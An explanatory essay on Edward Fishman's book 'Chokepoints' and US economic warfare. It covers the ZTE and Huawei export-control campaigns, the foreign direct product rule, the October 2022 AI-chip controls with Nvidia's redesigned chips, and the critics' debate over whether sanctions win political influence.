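# Edward Fishman's "Chokepoints" and US semiconductor export controls on China

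## Edward Fishman and the argument of "Chokepoints"

Edward Fishman's *Chokepoints* (2025) is a history of how the United States learned to use its hold over finance and technology against other states. Fishman worked on sanctions in the US government between 2011 and 2017. His subject is economic warfare, the use of sanctions, export controls, tariffs and similar measures to weaken or coerce another state. He uses "chokepoint" to mean a part of the world economy that one country or close coalition dominates, that others cannot soon replace, and that its controller can cut off with little harm to itself. The US dollar is the leading example. Advanced semiconductors, including the processors that train and run AI models, are another, and the US effort to keep them from China is one of the book's main episodes.

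Sanctions and export controls are separate instruments in US law. Sanctions, which the Treasury or the State Department usually imposes, cut people and companies off from the US financial system. The Commerce Department administers export controls, which forbid the sale of particular goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence. Fishman told Varg Folkman in January 2026, in *Edward Fishman on the evolution of economic statecraft*, that this distinction can confuse more than it clarifies. He prefers to ask where the leverage comes from. Financial sanctions draw on the dollar, while chip controls draw on Nvidia's designs and on the manufacturing equipment of American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.

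### Career and sources

Fishman started at the Treasury in 2011, a week after leaving university, as special assistant to David Cohen, who then ran the department's sanctions policy. He worked on the State Department's Iran sanctions team in 2013 and 2014, a period that included the interim nuclear deal of November 2013, and spent part of 2014 at the Pentagon on the staff of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. When Russia annexed Crimea that year, the State Department had no Russia sanctions programme. Fishman volunteered, became the department's lead on Russia and Europe sanctions, and helped negotiate the measures with the European Union. From 2015 to 2017 he served on the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house strategy office.

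Fishman's Pentagon posting left him with a lasting complaint about sanctions planning. In Anderson and Fishman's *Chokepoints* (2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, he says that military planners write and rehearse plans for every contingency they can think of, while officials planning sanctions rush to the Situation Room and improvise once a crisis has begun. He would like a government department for economic statecraft.

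After 2017 he worked for two transport technology companies, Zoox and Via, and then taught at Columbia University. He has directed the Greenberg Center for Geoeconomics at the Council on Foreign Relations since 2026. The Council's biography, *Edward Fishman*, lists Columbia as a secondary affiliation, but many pages, including the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Edward Fishman*, still list it as his main one.

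Fishman had left government before the cut-off of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, the controls on Huawei in 2019 and 2020 and the chip rules of October 2022, so he took no part in them. The book's British publisher says it is based on research, personal experience and interviews with key players, and the China chapters must rely mainly on the research and interviews. Alex Zerden (2025), a former Treasury official, finds in *A Primer on 21st-Century Economic Weapons* that the book is at its best on Russia in 2014, where Fishman could draw on his own experience and his access to decision-makers. Readers of the China chapters should arguably bear in mind that officials who recall a policy afterwards may make it look more deliberate than it was.

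### Economic war without a navy

Fishman argues that for most of history, a state needed broad international backing, warships, or both to put serious economic pressure on a rival. To enforce the United Nations embargo on Iraq, for example, a multinational naval force patrolled the Persian Gulf around the clock for thirteen years, until 2003. Today the head of the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the Treasury office that administers sanctions, can do more damage by signing a document. Fishman compares this change to the arrival of air power, which let a state bomb an enemy's factories at far less risk to its own soldiers.

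Two developments made this possible. The first was globalisation, which created the chokepoints. This began in the 1970s, when President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold and a deal with Saudi Arabia helped to create the petrodollar. It continued in the 1990s, when the former Soviet bloc and China joined the same financial system and supply chains. The second was American law, which then turned private companies into enforcers. Fishman calls their compliance officers the "infantry" of American economic war. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid nearly $9 billion for violating US sanctions, which Fishman says wiped out its net income for the year, and other banks took the fine as a warning.

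Fishman conceded to Anderson that technology companies do hardly any of the enforcement for chips that banks do for sanctions. They regard China as a giant market, have never paid a fine large enough to hurt their results, and have not built compliance departments like those of banks. It would also be awkward for the government to fine a chip company $10 billion after declaring the industry important enough for $52 billion in public money. This is a serious weakness in the argument, since a chokepoint that exists on paper gives little leverage if the firms that control it look for ways around the rules.

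The book covers history up to 2010 in about a hundred pages and the following fifteen years in about three hundred. Fishman chose Iran, Russia and China partly for their size and partly because, in his view, American officials invented most of their economic weapons for use against these countries and reused them elsewhere. He dates the age of economic warfare from 2006, according to The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2025). That year Stuart Levey, a Treasury official, began warning the heads of the world's largest banks to drop their Iranian business. Congress later threatened foreign companies with penalties for dealing with Iran, known as secondary sanctions, and by 2012 Iran had lost nearly all access to the dollar.

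The United States and Europe imposed narrower sanctions on Russia in 2014. They limited Russian state banks' ability to raise money on Western capital markets and denied oil companies the technology for Arctic, deepwater and shale drilling, hoping to limit Russia's future growth without causing an immediate oil shock. In 2022, after the full invasion of Ukraine, they froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and then barred Western insurers and brokers from handling Russian oil sold above a set price.

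The China episode falls between the two Russian ones, and its logic differs from that of the sanctions on Iran and the 2014 sanctions on Russia. Fishman told Folkman that during his years in government, anyone who proposed sanctions simply to hold back another country's development "would be shot down". Sanctions were meant to change a state's behavior, and they could be lifted once it did. The first Trump administration's tariffs and export controls on China set no such condition. They aimed to slow China's technological development and remake the trading relationship, and some of them were meant to be permanent. Fishman also concludes that restriction alone does not win a technology race. The United States has to invest at home as well, and China has more experience with that kind of industrial policy.

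Much of the underlying theory is older than the book. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 paper and expanded on it in their book *Underground Empire*. They argue that global networks of money and information run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can spy on the traffic through it and deny others access. In *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, a conversation with Paul Krugman (2026), Farrell traced the idea to the pair's earlier research on transatlantic privacy disputes, in which they had studied SWIFT, the messaging system behind international bank transfers. Fishman adds a history of what particular officials tried, whom they had to persuade and how the measures reached companies. Zerden thinks this mixture of diplomatic history and technical explanation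 sets the book apart from the many others like it.

### The impossible trinity

Fishman did not set out to write theory, and he wrote the conclusion last. He believes that individuals make history, but he was troubled by a trend that individual choices could not easily explain. By his count, each president since George W. Bush had imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of the one before. He explains the trend with an "impossible trinity" of economic interdependence, economic security and geopolitical competition, any two of which can coexist, but not all three.

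In Fishman's account, the West and the Soviet Union competed intensely during the Cold War but traded little, so each felt economically secure. In the 1990s the competition seemed to be over, and American and European companies came to rely on cheap Chinese parts and Russian gas without worrying that a friendly government would cut them off. Over the past ten to fifteen years, competition has returned while the interdependence has remained, and Beijing and Moscow have lost their sense of security as much as Washington has. Fishman sees the spread of sanctions, tariffs and export controls as a haphazard attempt to adapt the world economy to the new politics.

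Fishman expects interdependence to break down, and he sees two ways this could happen. Countries could form blocs that trade heavily within themselves and little with each other, much as in the Cold War, or every nation could fend for itself. The second outcome worries him more, because a state that cannot count on buying what it needs may be tempted to seize it. He mentions President Trump's interest in Greenland's minerals as an example of similar thinking. The trinity is limited as an explanation because the security lost in Fishman's account is a feeling, which makes the scheme easy to apply after the event and hard to test beforehand.

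### What counts as a chokepoint

In 2025 Fishman defined a chokepoint by two features, a dominant position and a lack of substitutes. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Fishman (2026) sets three conditions. A single country or a coalition of close allies must hold a dominant, concentrated share of the market, substitutes must be unavailable in the short term, and the country or coalition must be able to inflict substantial pain on the target while suffering little itself. Dominance here means something close to a monopoly. The dollar is on one side of nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which are used in strong magnets and many electronics.

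The United States has too small a share of world imports for its tariffs to work as a chokepoint. When Trump announced levies on nearly every country in April 2025, he relied on the United States having the biggest market in the world. It is the largest importer, but it takes only about 13 percent of world imports. A typical country that lost the American market could still sell to the other 87 percent, whereas the target of a true chokepoint is left with about a tenth of the market. Brazil and China both sold much less to the United States in 2025, but both set annual records for total exports.

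Canada is a large exception to the average, since more than three-quarters of its exports go to the United States and its pipelines cannot be redirected. Fishman's third condition is the one that matters here. The economist David Henderson estimated that a 25 percent tariff on Canada would cost Americans about $700 per household, and it would also disrupt car manufacturing and raise fuel and electricity prices. The administration exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the effective tariff rate on Canada was 3.1 percent, the lowest for any major US trading partner.

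Medical masks are not a chokepoint because other producers can quickly replace the lost supply. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China and made less than a tenth at home. As the coronavirus spread, Beijing curbed exports to supply its own population, and American shelves emptied. By the summer masks were plentiful, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95s, the close-fitting medical type. Masks are simple to make and need little capital, so a near-monopoly over them gives only temporary leverage.

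The example also shows that the test is imprecise. The months of shortage came during the worst part of an emergency, when public health authorities discouraged people from wearing masks so that doctors and nurses could have them. Fishman considers a gap of some months too short to make masks a chokepoint, but considers two years, the optimistic US estimate for escaping dependence on Chinese rare earths, long enough to make that market one. He does not specify a cutoff between the two. A government under threat would presumably want to know how long it could hold out, which depends as much on its stockpiles and the crisis as on the product.

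### Three purposes and a feedback loop

Fishman says a government can use a chokepoint for three purposes. Stigmatisation signals disapproval, as when Washington sanctions a corrupt dictator without expecting reform. Attrition weakens a rival's capabilities whether or not its behaviour changes, and Fishman puts both Trump's and Biden's chip controls on China in this category. Coercion tries to change a government's choices by deterring an act or compelling one.

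The distinction matters because the purposes can require opposite policies. For example, to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan with economic pressure, Washington should let China grow more dependent on American technology and hold the cutoff in reserve, so that the threat is as strong as possible when Xi Jinping considers an attack. To make an invasion less likely to succeed, Washington should cut China off now, while there is still time for the loss to weaken its forces. A policy that does some of each uses up the leverage without getting the full benefit of either.

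Fishman also warns against tightening restrictions gradually. A target starts to find other suppliers and invest in its own as soon as a measure takes effect, so each further step may have less effect than the last.

Each time Washington uses a chokepoint, countries other than the target also take steps to insulate themselves from it, which weakens the chokepoint somewhat. Fishman calls this a "dangerous feedback loop". After watching the 2014 Crimea sanctions, China launched its own system for clearing renminbi payments in 2015. The system now has roughly 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. Fishman thinks China wants a parallel payment channel as insurance, which it could expand quickly if the United States cut China off. He does not regard the system as a serious rival to the dollar.

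Fishman draws his evidence on how to slow the loop from two episodes involving Russia. In 2018 the Trump administration sanctioned the aluminium company Rusal without allies, and the Russian central bank moved its dollars mainly into euros, with some into renminbi and gold. In 2022 the issuers of the euro, the pound and the yen joined the United States in freezing Russia's reserves, and over the next three years the dollar gained share in international payments at the expense of those currencies. No major Western currency looked safer than the others, so there was less reason to leave the dollar. Fishman concludes that the United States needs its allies less to make sanctions hurt than to protect the chokepoint that gives sanctions their power. He thinks rhetoric about restraint has achieved nothing under either party, so he also wants Congress to place whole sectors off limits to sanctions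 unless it approves them, and to restrict the president's power to sanction treaty allies.

### What the reviewers dispute

*Chokepoints* was a bestseller and a finalist for the Financial Times business book prize. Publications from *National Review* to *New Left Review* reviewed it, the latter in Rob Lucas's November 2026 essay "The Stranglers". Even admiring reviewers tended to question whether economic pain turns into political influence. Michael Mastanduno, a political scientist at Dartmouth, wrote in *Business Economics* that the cases prove economic weapons can impose costs, but that their record in winning influence has been disappointing. Chris Clague made a similar point in his *Survival* review, "Sanctions: Failure by Other Means". Katja Bego, in *International Affairs*, stressed how little sanctions achieve against a government willing to absorb the cost.

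The most detailed version of this objection is in the London Review of Books' review of *Chokepoints*, which starts with Iran, the case that should best support Fishman's argument. Iran's currency collapsed in 2012, voters elected Hassan Rouhani in 2013 on a promise to negotiate, and a nuclear deal followed in 2015. Fishman attributes the turn to a "psychological shift" among the Iranian elite. The reviewer replies that he never quite explains how hardship changed the balance between factions or the supreme leader's calculations, and that the threat of military action may have mattered too. The deal disappointed Iran because European banks, still afraid of fines, stayed away even where the law let them return. Trump abandoned the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions. The economy collapsed again, but this time the regime enriched more uranium, and the United States bombed its enrichment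 sites in 2025 and went to war in 2026.

Fishman also cites the 2018 campaign, as proof that the United States can wreck an economy without allied support. Both readings are sound, and together they make the critics' case fairly well, because the policy failed even though the pain was real. Fishman could answer with what he told Anderson, that pain is only a means and that big diplomatic victories need coalitions, which Obama had over Iran and Trump did not. He could also repeat the argument of his 2026 essay, which blames a lack of political will and points out that Biden held back from aggressive oil sanctions on Russia even though polls showed most Americans were ready to pay more for fuel. The argument about political will is harder to accept as a general defence, because one can say of almost any failed sanction that it should have been tougher. His category of attrition is a better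 reply, but only for measures that never aimed to change behaviour. Those should be judged by how much capability the target lost and how fast it recovered.

Max Harris, in the *Financial Times*, complained that Fishman "erased himself too thoroughly" from events he took part in and too seldom said what he thought of the policies. Fishman has since been more open about his views. The essay takes positions on nearly every subject it covers, and in interviews he has criticised the Biden administration, in which several of the book's leading figures served, for its caution on Russian oil.

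Zerden criticises the book for leaving out prosecutors and financial regulators, the law against imports made with Uyghur forced labour, investment screening, North Korea and Venezuela, and the humanitarian effects of sanctions. Fishman defends his choice of cases by saying that the important weapons originated in the campaigns he covers. This explains the missing countries better than the missing tools, and it does not address the humanitarian effects. He has since written that even symbolic sanctions can drive banks out of poor countries and cause suffering, and he has suggested abolishing at least a dozen sanctions programmes.

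Quinn Slobodian goes furthest in *Damming the Big Ocean* (*The New York Review of Books*, June 2026). He reads Fishman's story as one of failure, which has left the United States "arguably more isolated and vulnerable than ever", and doubts that Fishman quite sees it. Repeated use of the chokepoints has pushed adversaries towards alternatives and made some allies wary. Fishman had already granted much of this in his essay, published shortly before the review. He writes that American advantages have eroded, partly because Washington used them carelessly, but he takes this as a reason for discipline and closer work with allies, and he still considers the main American chokepoints harder to escape than China's.

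*The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) questions whether discipline would be enough. Farrell criticises a way of thinking he finds in both Washington and Beijing, in which each power tries to control as many chokepoints as it can and deny them to others. Each step may be prudent on its own, but together they produce a security dilemma, in which one country's precautions look like threats to another and everyone ends up less safe. Fishman recognises a version of this problem among allies, and cites research by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger on how countries that leave a shared market one by one make it less worthwhile for the rest to stay. He recommends that allies build trusted supply chains together. Towards China, he recommends deterrence backed by credible options for escalation. This requires the US to maintain leverage which,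 on Farrell's account, gives China a reason to build more of its own.

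## The campaign against ZTE and Huawei, 2016–2020

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, had begun selling American technology to Iran by January 2010, in breach of the US embargo. It won contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars to build phone networks there, and it made 283 shipments of controlled goods to North Korea. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017) describes how ZTE planned a chain of shell companies to hide the Iranian trade. ZTE kept selling during the investigation, and in early 2016 a team of 13 employees destroyed records and deleted the team's emails every night.

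On 7 March 2016 the Commerce Department put ZTE on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence, but then granted a temporary reprieve while it negotiated with the company. A year later ZTE admitted liability and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, split between the Commerce, Justice and Treasury departments. It had to pay $892 million at once. Commerce suspended the remaining $300 million and a seven-year "denial order" on condition that ZTE kept to the agreement.

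### The order that stopped ZTE

A denial order is harsher than the Entity List because it forbids the trade outright instead of making suppliers apply for a licence. The U.S. Department of Commerce activated ZTE's denial order on 15 April 2018, after finding that the company had lied about punishing the staff responsible. ZTE had promised action against 39 employees. According to the department's *Order Activating Denial Order*, it sent the promised letters of reprimand only after officials asked for proof in February 2018, and all but one of the employees had received their 2016 bonuses.

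American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra, including the Qualcomm chips in its phones. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the order, ZTE announced that it had ceased its main operations. Days later President Trump, who had spoken to Xi Jinping, tweeted that China was losing too many jobs because of the ban and that he had told the Commerce Department to find a solution. The department announced a settlement on 7 June and lifted the order in July. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018), ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior leadership, and accepted ten years of oversight by monitors the department chose.

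In Top Traders Unplugged's *The New Age of Economic Warfare* (2025), Fishman says several people involved in the exchange between the two presidents told him that Trump agreed because he thought Xi might owe him a favour later. The administration's China hawks were dismayed, but they had discovered how badly a large Chinese manufacturer could suffer without American chips. Financial sanctions on China had always looked too drastic to use. According to Fishman, Matt Pottinger, who ran China policy on the National Security Council, learned from the ZTE case that export controls could work instead.

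### Huawei and the gap in the Entity List

Huawei was a much larger target. It led the market for 5G networks, and Fishman says its equipment was the best available and cost about 30 percent less than its rivals'. American officials feared that Beijing could use the equipment to spy on other countries or shut down their networks. An excerpt from *Chokepoints* in The Wire China begins in April 2019, when news leaked that Britain would let Huawei help build its 5G network. Pottinger flew to London to object but failed to change the decision. Steven Mnuchin's Treasury would not support a tougher line on Beijing, so Pottinger worked through Wilbur Ross's Commerce Department instead.

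Commerce added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019, with a presumption that it would refuse licences to supply them. The book says that this "hardly made a dent in Huawei's business", whereas Fishman said in the podcast that it did "quite a bit of damage" before the company recovered. Huawei's accounts mostly support the book, since revenue grew by 19 percent in 2019 to 859 billion yuan. But outside China, new Huawei phones lost Google's apps and became much harder to sell.

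The listing covered only goods subject to US export rules, which excluded most of what Huawei bought from Asian factories. Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, could keep supplying Huawei. American chipmakers could also sell it some of the products they made abroad, but those that had kept production in the United States lost its business. Fishman reports that lobbyists for the US semiconductor industry, who wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits, joined Commerce officials in looking for a stronger measure. Their efforts contributed to the most powerful measure of the campaign.

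### One chip under three versions of the rule

US officials settled on the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959 and extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The 2020 change to the rule affected chips such as a phone processor designed in China by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon and manufactured in Taiwan by TSMC, on a production line that includes machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research.

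Until May 2020, TSMC could legally send this chip to Huawei without a licence. Foreign-made goods normally came under US rules only if controlled American content made up more than a quarter of their value. The American machines used to make the chip stayed in TSMC's factory, so their value did not count towards that share. The existing product rule depended on how goods were made, but it covered only a narrow range of sensitive items, such as missile components, and not phone processors.

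On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department wrote a special version of the rule for Huawei. A chip now needed a licence if Huawei or a listed affiliate had designed it and the manufacturer had used certain American technology or equipment to make it. A single American machine was enough to meet the second condition if it was essential to production, however little it contributed to the chip's value. HiSilicon's processor met both conditions. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and had until 14 September to deliver the chips it had already started.

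Huawei could still buy a standard processor designed by another company, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, even if TSMC made it on the same machines. On 17 August the department removed this option by dropping the condition about who had designed the chip. A supplier now needed a licence for any chip made with the specified American technology if it knew that the chip was going to Huawei or into a Huawei product. The department later licensed Qualcomm to sell processors to Huawei for older 4G phones, so the ban was not total.

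Fishman's excerpt does not distinguish between the May and August rule changes. He says the May rule could stop sales to Huawei of chips made anywhere in the world with American technology, which fits the August version better. He also says the rule gave TSMC a choice between selling to Huawei and buying American technology. This is a fair summary of the commercial threat but not of the law, which required a licence for particular sales and let TSMC keep buying American machines as long as it complied.

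In Fishman's account, a rule about chips could work like a secondary sanction on a bank because in both cases Washington controls something that a foreign company needs, and can therefore influence the company's dealings with a third party. By the book's figures, American firms contributed 39 percent of the value in the semiconductor supply chain and Chinese firms 6 percent. Huawei provided more than 15 percent of TSMC's revenue, yet TSMC complied, and its total revenue still rose by about a quarter in 2020 as other customers took up the capacity. This is good evidence for Fishman's condition that using a chokepoint should do little harm to the controller's own side.

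### Who drove the campaign

According to Fishman, Attorney General William Barr played the decisive role in May 2020. The FBI had told the White House that Huawei equipment near military bases in the Midwest could disrupt communications about nuclear weapons. Barr argued in the Situation Room that if Huawei came to dominate 5G, China would gain more economic leverage than the United States had ever had from sanctions. Within days of the new rule, the British government began an emergency review of Huawei because no one could be sure the company could maintain its equipment without advanced chips. Britain banned Huawei from its 5G network in July, at a cost of about £2 billion and a delay of up to three years. Fishman writes that China's new security law for Hong Kong also influenced the decision.

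Fishman gave a less orderly account in an interview with Folkman. He attributed the 2019 controls to Trump's frustration that Xi had gone back on promises in the trade talks, and the tightening in 2020 largely to anger over the pandemic. In between, he said, Trump spent much of his first term pursuing a trade deal. The two accounts can both be true, because Pottinger may have had a strategy ready that Trump approved only when he was angry with Beijing. But the interview makes the policy look less deliberate than the book excerpt does, and more dependent on the president's mood.

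Edward Fishman says in Center on Global Energy Policy's *How Economic Warfare Impacts Energy* that the first Trump administration "pioneered the use of export controls against Huawei". He also argues in the excerpt that Beijing retaliated much more mildly than people had feared. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under President Biden, told The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that there was "a continuity of action" between the two administrations. The Biden administration later applied the product rule much more widely.

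Fishman mostly criticizes the campaign's purpose and method. Trump insulted allies whose help would have made the campaign easier, and his officials offered China no way to get the penalties lifted. Over time, he writes, economic damage to China "became an end in and of itself". He also thinks the apparent success of 2020 made Washington "a bit giddy" (Anderson and Fishman) about export controls before technology companies had any real habit of enforcing them.

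### Huawei's losses and recovery

Huawei had stockpiled chips, and its revenue rose slightly in 2020, to 891 billion yuan. The following year it fell 29 percent, to 637 billion. The company had shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and was briefly the world's largest seller in the spring of 2020, but it shipped only about 35 million in 2021. Part of the fall came from the sale of its cheaper brand, Honor, in November 2020. Huawei sold Honor because the controls prevented it from obtaining the parts.

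In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor was made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC using a 7-nanometre process. The number labels a generation of chipmaking, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same space. Many in Washington were surprised that SMIC could make such a chip in quantity. The chip was still a generation behind the 5-nanometre processor that TSMC had made for Huawei's flagship phone in 2020. Huawei's revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan by 2024, but the company never regained its former place in the phone market outside China.

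Fishman classifies Trump's chip controls as attrition, and how well they worked depends on which capability one measures. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Cold War export controls and their lessons for China policy, concludes that Huawei "adapted and roared back, arguably stronger", by developing its own technology and moving into new products. This describes Huawei's business reasonably well, but it describes the company's position in AI chips poorly.

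In 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC made it, according to Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, he says that after losing access to TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and that the one it made then was substantially worse. Huawei's best chip at the time of the interview, the Ascend 910C, roughly matched a three-year-old Nvidia chip on paper. Its published plans for 2026 included nothing better, and at least one of the chips due that year would be slower. Bloomberg had reported that Huawei would make about 600,000 Ascend chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia was making about 5 million chips a year, and McGuire estimated that each was five or six times as good as Huawei's.

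McGuire had helped to run the policy he was defending, and he acknowledged that outside estimates of Huawei's output varied widely. He also said that TSMC had made many of Huawei's recent AI processors, which reached the company illegally. If so, the rule did not fully cut Huawei off from TSMC, but Huawei's use of those chips also suggests that SMIC could not meet its needs. SMIC's 7-nanometre lines also have to supply more than 50 million phone chips a year, so the phones that mark Huawei's recovery take up capacity that could otherwise be used for its AI chips.

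### Whether ZTE is a precedent

In his 2026 essay, Fishman calls the ZTE case "a useful precedent" for credible threats that could force Beijing to back down. He is replying to the view that China can answer any American measure with a stronger one. ZTE nearly collapsed within weeks and survived only because Xi asked for mercy. Fishman concludes that Washington has enough leverage and lacks only the will to bear the pain of using it.

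The record supports the first half of this claim. A single order, drafted in one agency, did enough harm that China's leader had to intervene personally. But Washington was not asking Beijing for anything. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) calls the order a regulatory action "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions". The department had reasons to say this during trade talks even if it were untrue, but GZERO Media's *High-Tech Acrobatics* also reports that the order apparently took the White House by surprise. ZTE made the concessions by paying the fines and accepting the monitors, and the U.S. government, rather than China's, changed its policy under pressure.

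Trump also seems to have got little of the favour he hoped for in return. In April 2018 China's commerce ministry signalled antitrust concerns about Qualcomm's $44 billion purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP, which trade experts read as a response to the ban, according to Fortune's *The U.S.-China Face-Off* (2018). Qualcomm gave up the purchase in July, less than two weeks after the ban ended, because Chinese approval had not arrived. China had also matched the first American tariffs earlier that month.

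Fishman could say that the ZTE reprieve proves his point about will, since the pressure was working and Trump removed it too soon. That is plausible, but it is a guess about what Beijing would have offered, and Beijing accepted no demand in that case. The Huawei controls lasted much longer and did more damage, but they did not make Beijing back down either. Fishman himself says they were not meant to, so they cannot show that a threat with clear terms would fail. The two cases show that the United States can cripple a Chinese company quickly, but whether it can change a Chinese government decision this way remains untested.

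Fishman argues that each use of a chokepoint drives others to find substitutes, which further weakens the precedent. Chinese commentators reacted to the ZTE order by demanding larger subsidies for domestic chips. An opinion piece in Fortune (2023) argues that the bans on ZTE and Huawei pushed China into self-sufficiency "far earlier than it would have otherwise". Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency and had been subsidising chipmakers for years before 2018, so the campaign probably did more to change what private companies wanted. Huawei had been content to have its best chips made in Taiwan, but after 2020 it became SMIC's most important customer and began developing chipmaking tools. ZTE had known since 2016 that Washington might cut it off, yet in 2018 it still depended on Qualcomm's chips. A Chinese phone company facing the same order today could buy chips domestically, though it could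 expect them to be slower and more expensive.

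## The October 2022 chip controls and the allies who had to join them

The Huawei rules applied to one company and its affiliates, but on 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department issued rules for the whole of China. They covered AI chips, the machines that make advanced chips, and Americans who help Chinese plants make advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the most expansive export control action in decades.

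### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce office that runs export controls, first required a licence to sell China any chip above certain limits, or a computer containing one, and would normally refuse it. A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended this to chips made abroad with American technology, so a Chinese company could no longer design such a chip and have TSMC make it. A separate provision covered parts for any Chinese supercomputer above 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion calculations a second.

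For chipmaking equipment, the bureau listed certain machines that deposit thin films of metal, and added a much broader restriction based on the customer. A supplier needed a licence to send any item covered by US export rules, even a spare part, to a Chinese plant that it knew was making advanced chips. Advanced chips were defined as processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and working memory (DRAM) with features of 18 nanometres or less. The bureau could consider applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from friendly countries, such as Samsung.

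The restriction on people went further. US citizens, permanent residents and American companies needed a licence to supply or service equipment for those plants, even if the equipment contained nothing American. The bureau relied on an existing power to stop Americans from supporting weapons programmes abroad. It argued that China mixes civilian and military industry so thoroughly that a supplier often cannot know what a chip is for. The American Institute of Physics reported that the provision put staff based in China in immediate danger of breaking the law. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

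### How Nvidia redesigned the A100

The limit applied to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing performance. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The bureau gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which scores 600 × 8 = 4,800.

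Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, performs 624 trillion such operations, which gives a score of 4,992. Its connection to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The chip therefore narrowly met both conditions.

In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same computing performance as the A100 but a connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. That was below the rule's threshold for connection speed, so Nvidia could sell the chip in China without a licence. The slower connection was a handicap in training large models, because the work is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. For work that fits on a few chips, the A800 was nearly as good as the A100. Nvidia later made the same change to the newer H100 and sold the result as the H800.

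The October 2023 revision dropped connection speed from the test. A score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a chip, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800. The bureau also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from selling several small, powerful chips in place of one large one. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368, just below a new threshold of 2,400 for chips of its density.

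### A lead "as large as possible"

The bureau justified the rules by citing nuclear weapons design, military modernisation and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim three weeks earlier, in a speech that ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* quotes. He said the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible", rather than try to stay only a couple of generations ahead as it had in the past.

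Fishman classifies the controls as attrition, and the record supports him. The bureau named nothing China could do to have the rules lifted, and it is hard to imagine a concession that would satisfy Sullivan's aim. Officials insisted that the policy was narrow, and Sullivan called it a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. But computing is useful in so much of the economy that restricting even a few computing technologies has broad effects.

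In Fishman's account, the Huawei campaign had left officials overconfident about export controls. Sullivan's speech, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*, suggests that Russia mattered too. He cited the technology restrictions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine as proof that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and even weaken their forces. In August the government had already told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* argues that this step made little sense alone, because China could in time have used imported machines to make its own chips.

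### Why the United States could not act alone

American companies dominate the design of AI chips, but they share the market for chipmaking equipment with Japanese and Dutch companies. ASML, which is Dutch, is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. It has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the export licence from 2019. ASML also leads in the older deep-ultraviolet machines, where its main rival is Nikon of Japan. The most capable of these use a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image. Chipmakers can use them to approach the most advanced processes by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and causes more defects.

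Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material before exposure and develop the pattern afterwards. It also competes with Applied Materials and Lam Research in equipment for etching and for depositing thin films. If the American companies had left the Chinese market and Tokyo Electron had stayed, it could have taken some of their orders.

The Biden administration issued the controls before reaching a deal with its allies. Three weeks later, Alan Estevez, who ran export controls, said in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) that he expected one in the near term. In the meantime, ASML could still sell deep-ultraviolet machines to China, according to *Stuck in the Middle with ASML* (Northrop, 2022). The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join in late January 2023. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor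 Export Controls Deal* reports that some officials preferred to call the deal an "understanding" because details were still open. It also says the American move "could have backfired disastrously" if the two countries had instead supplied what US companies no longer could.

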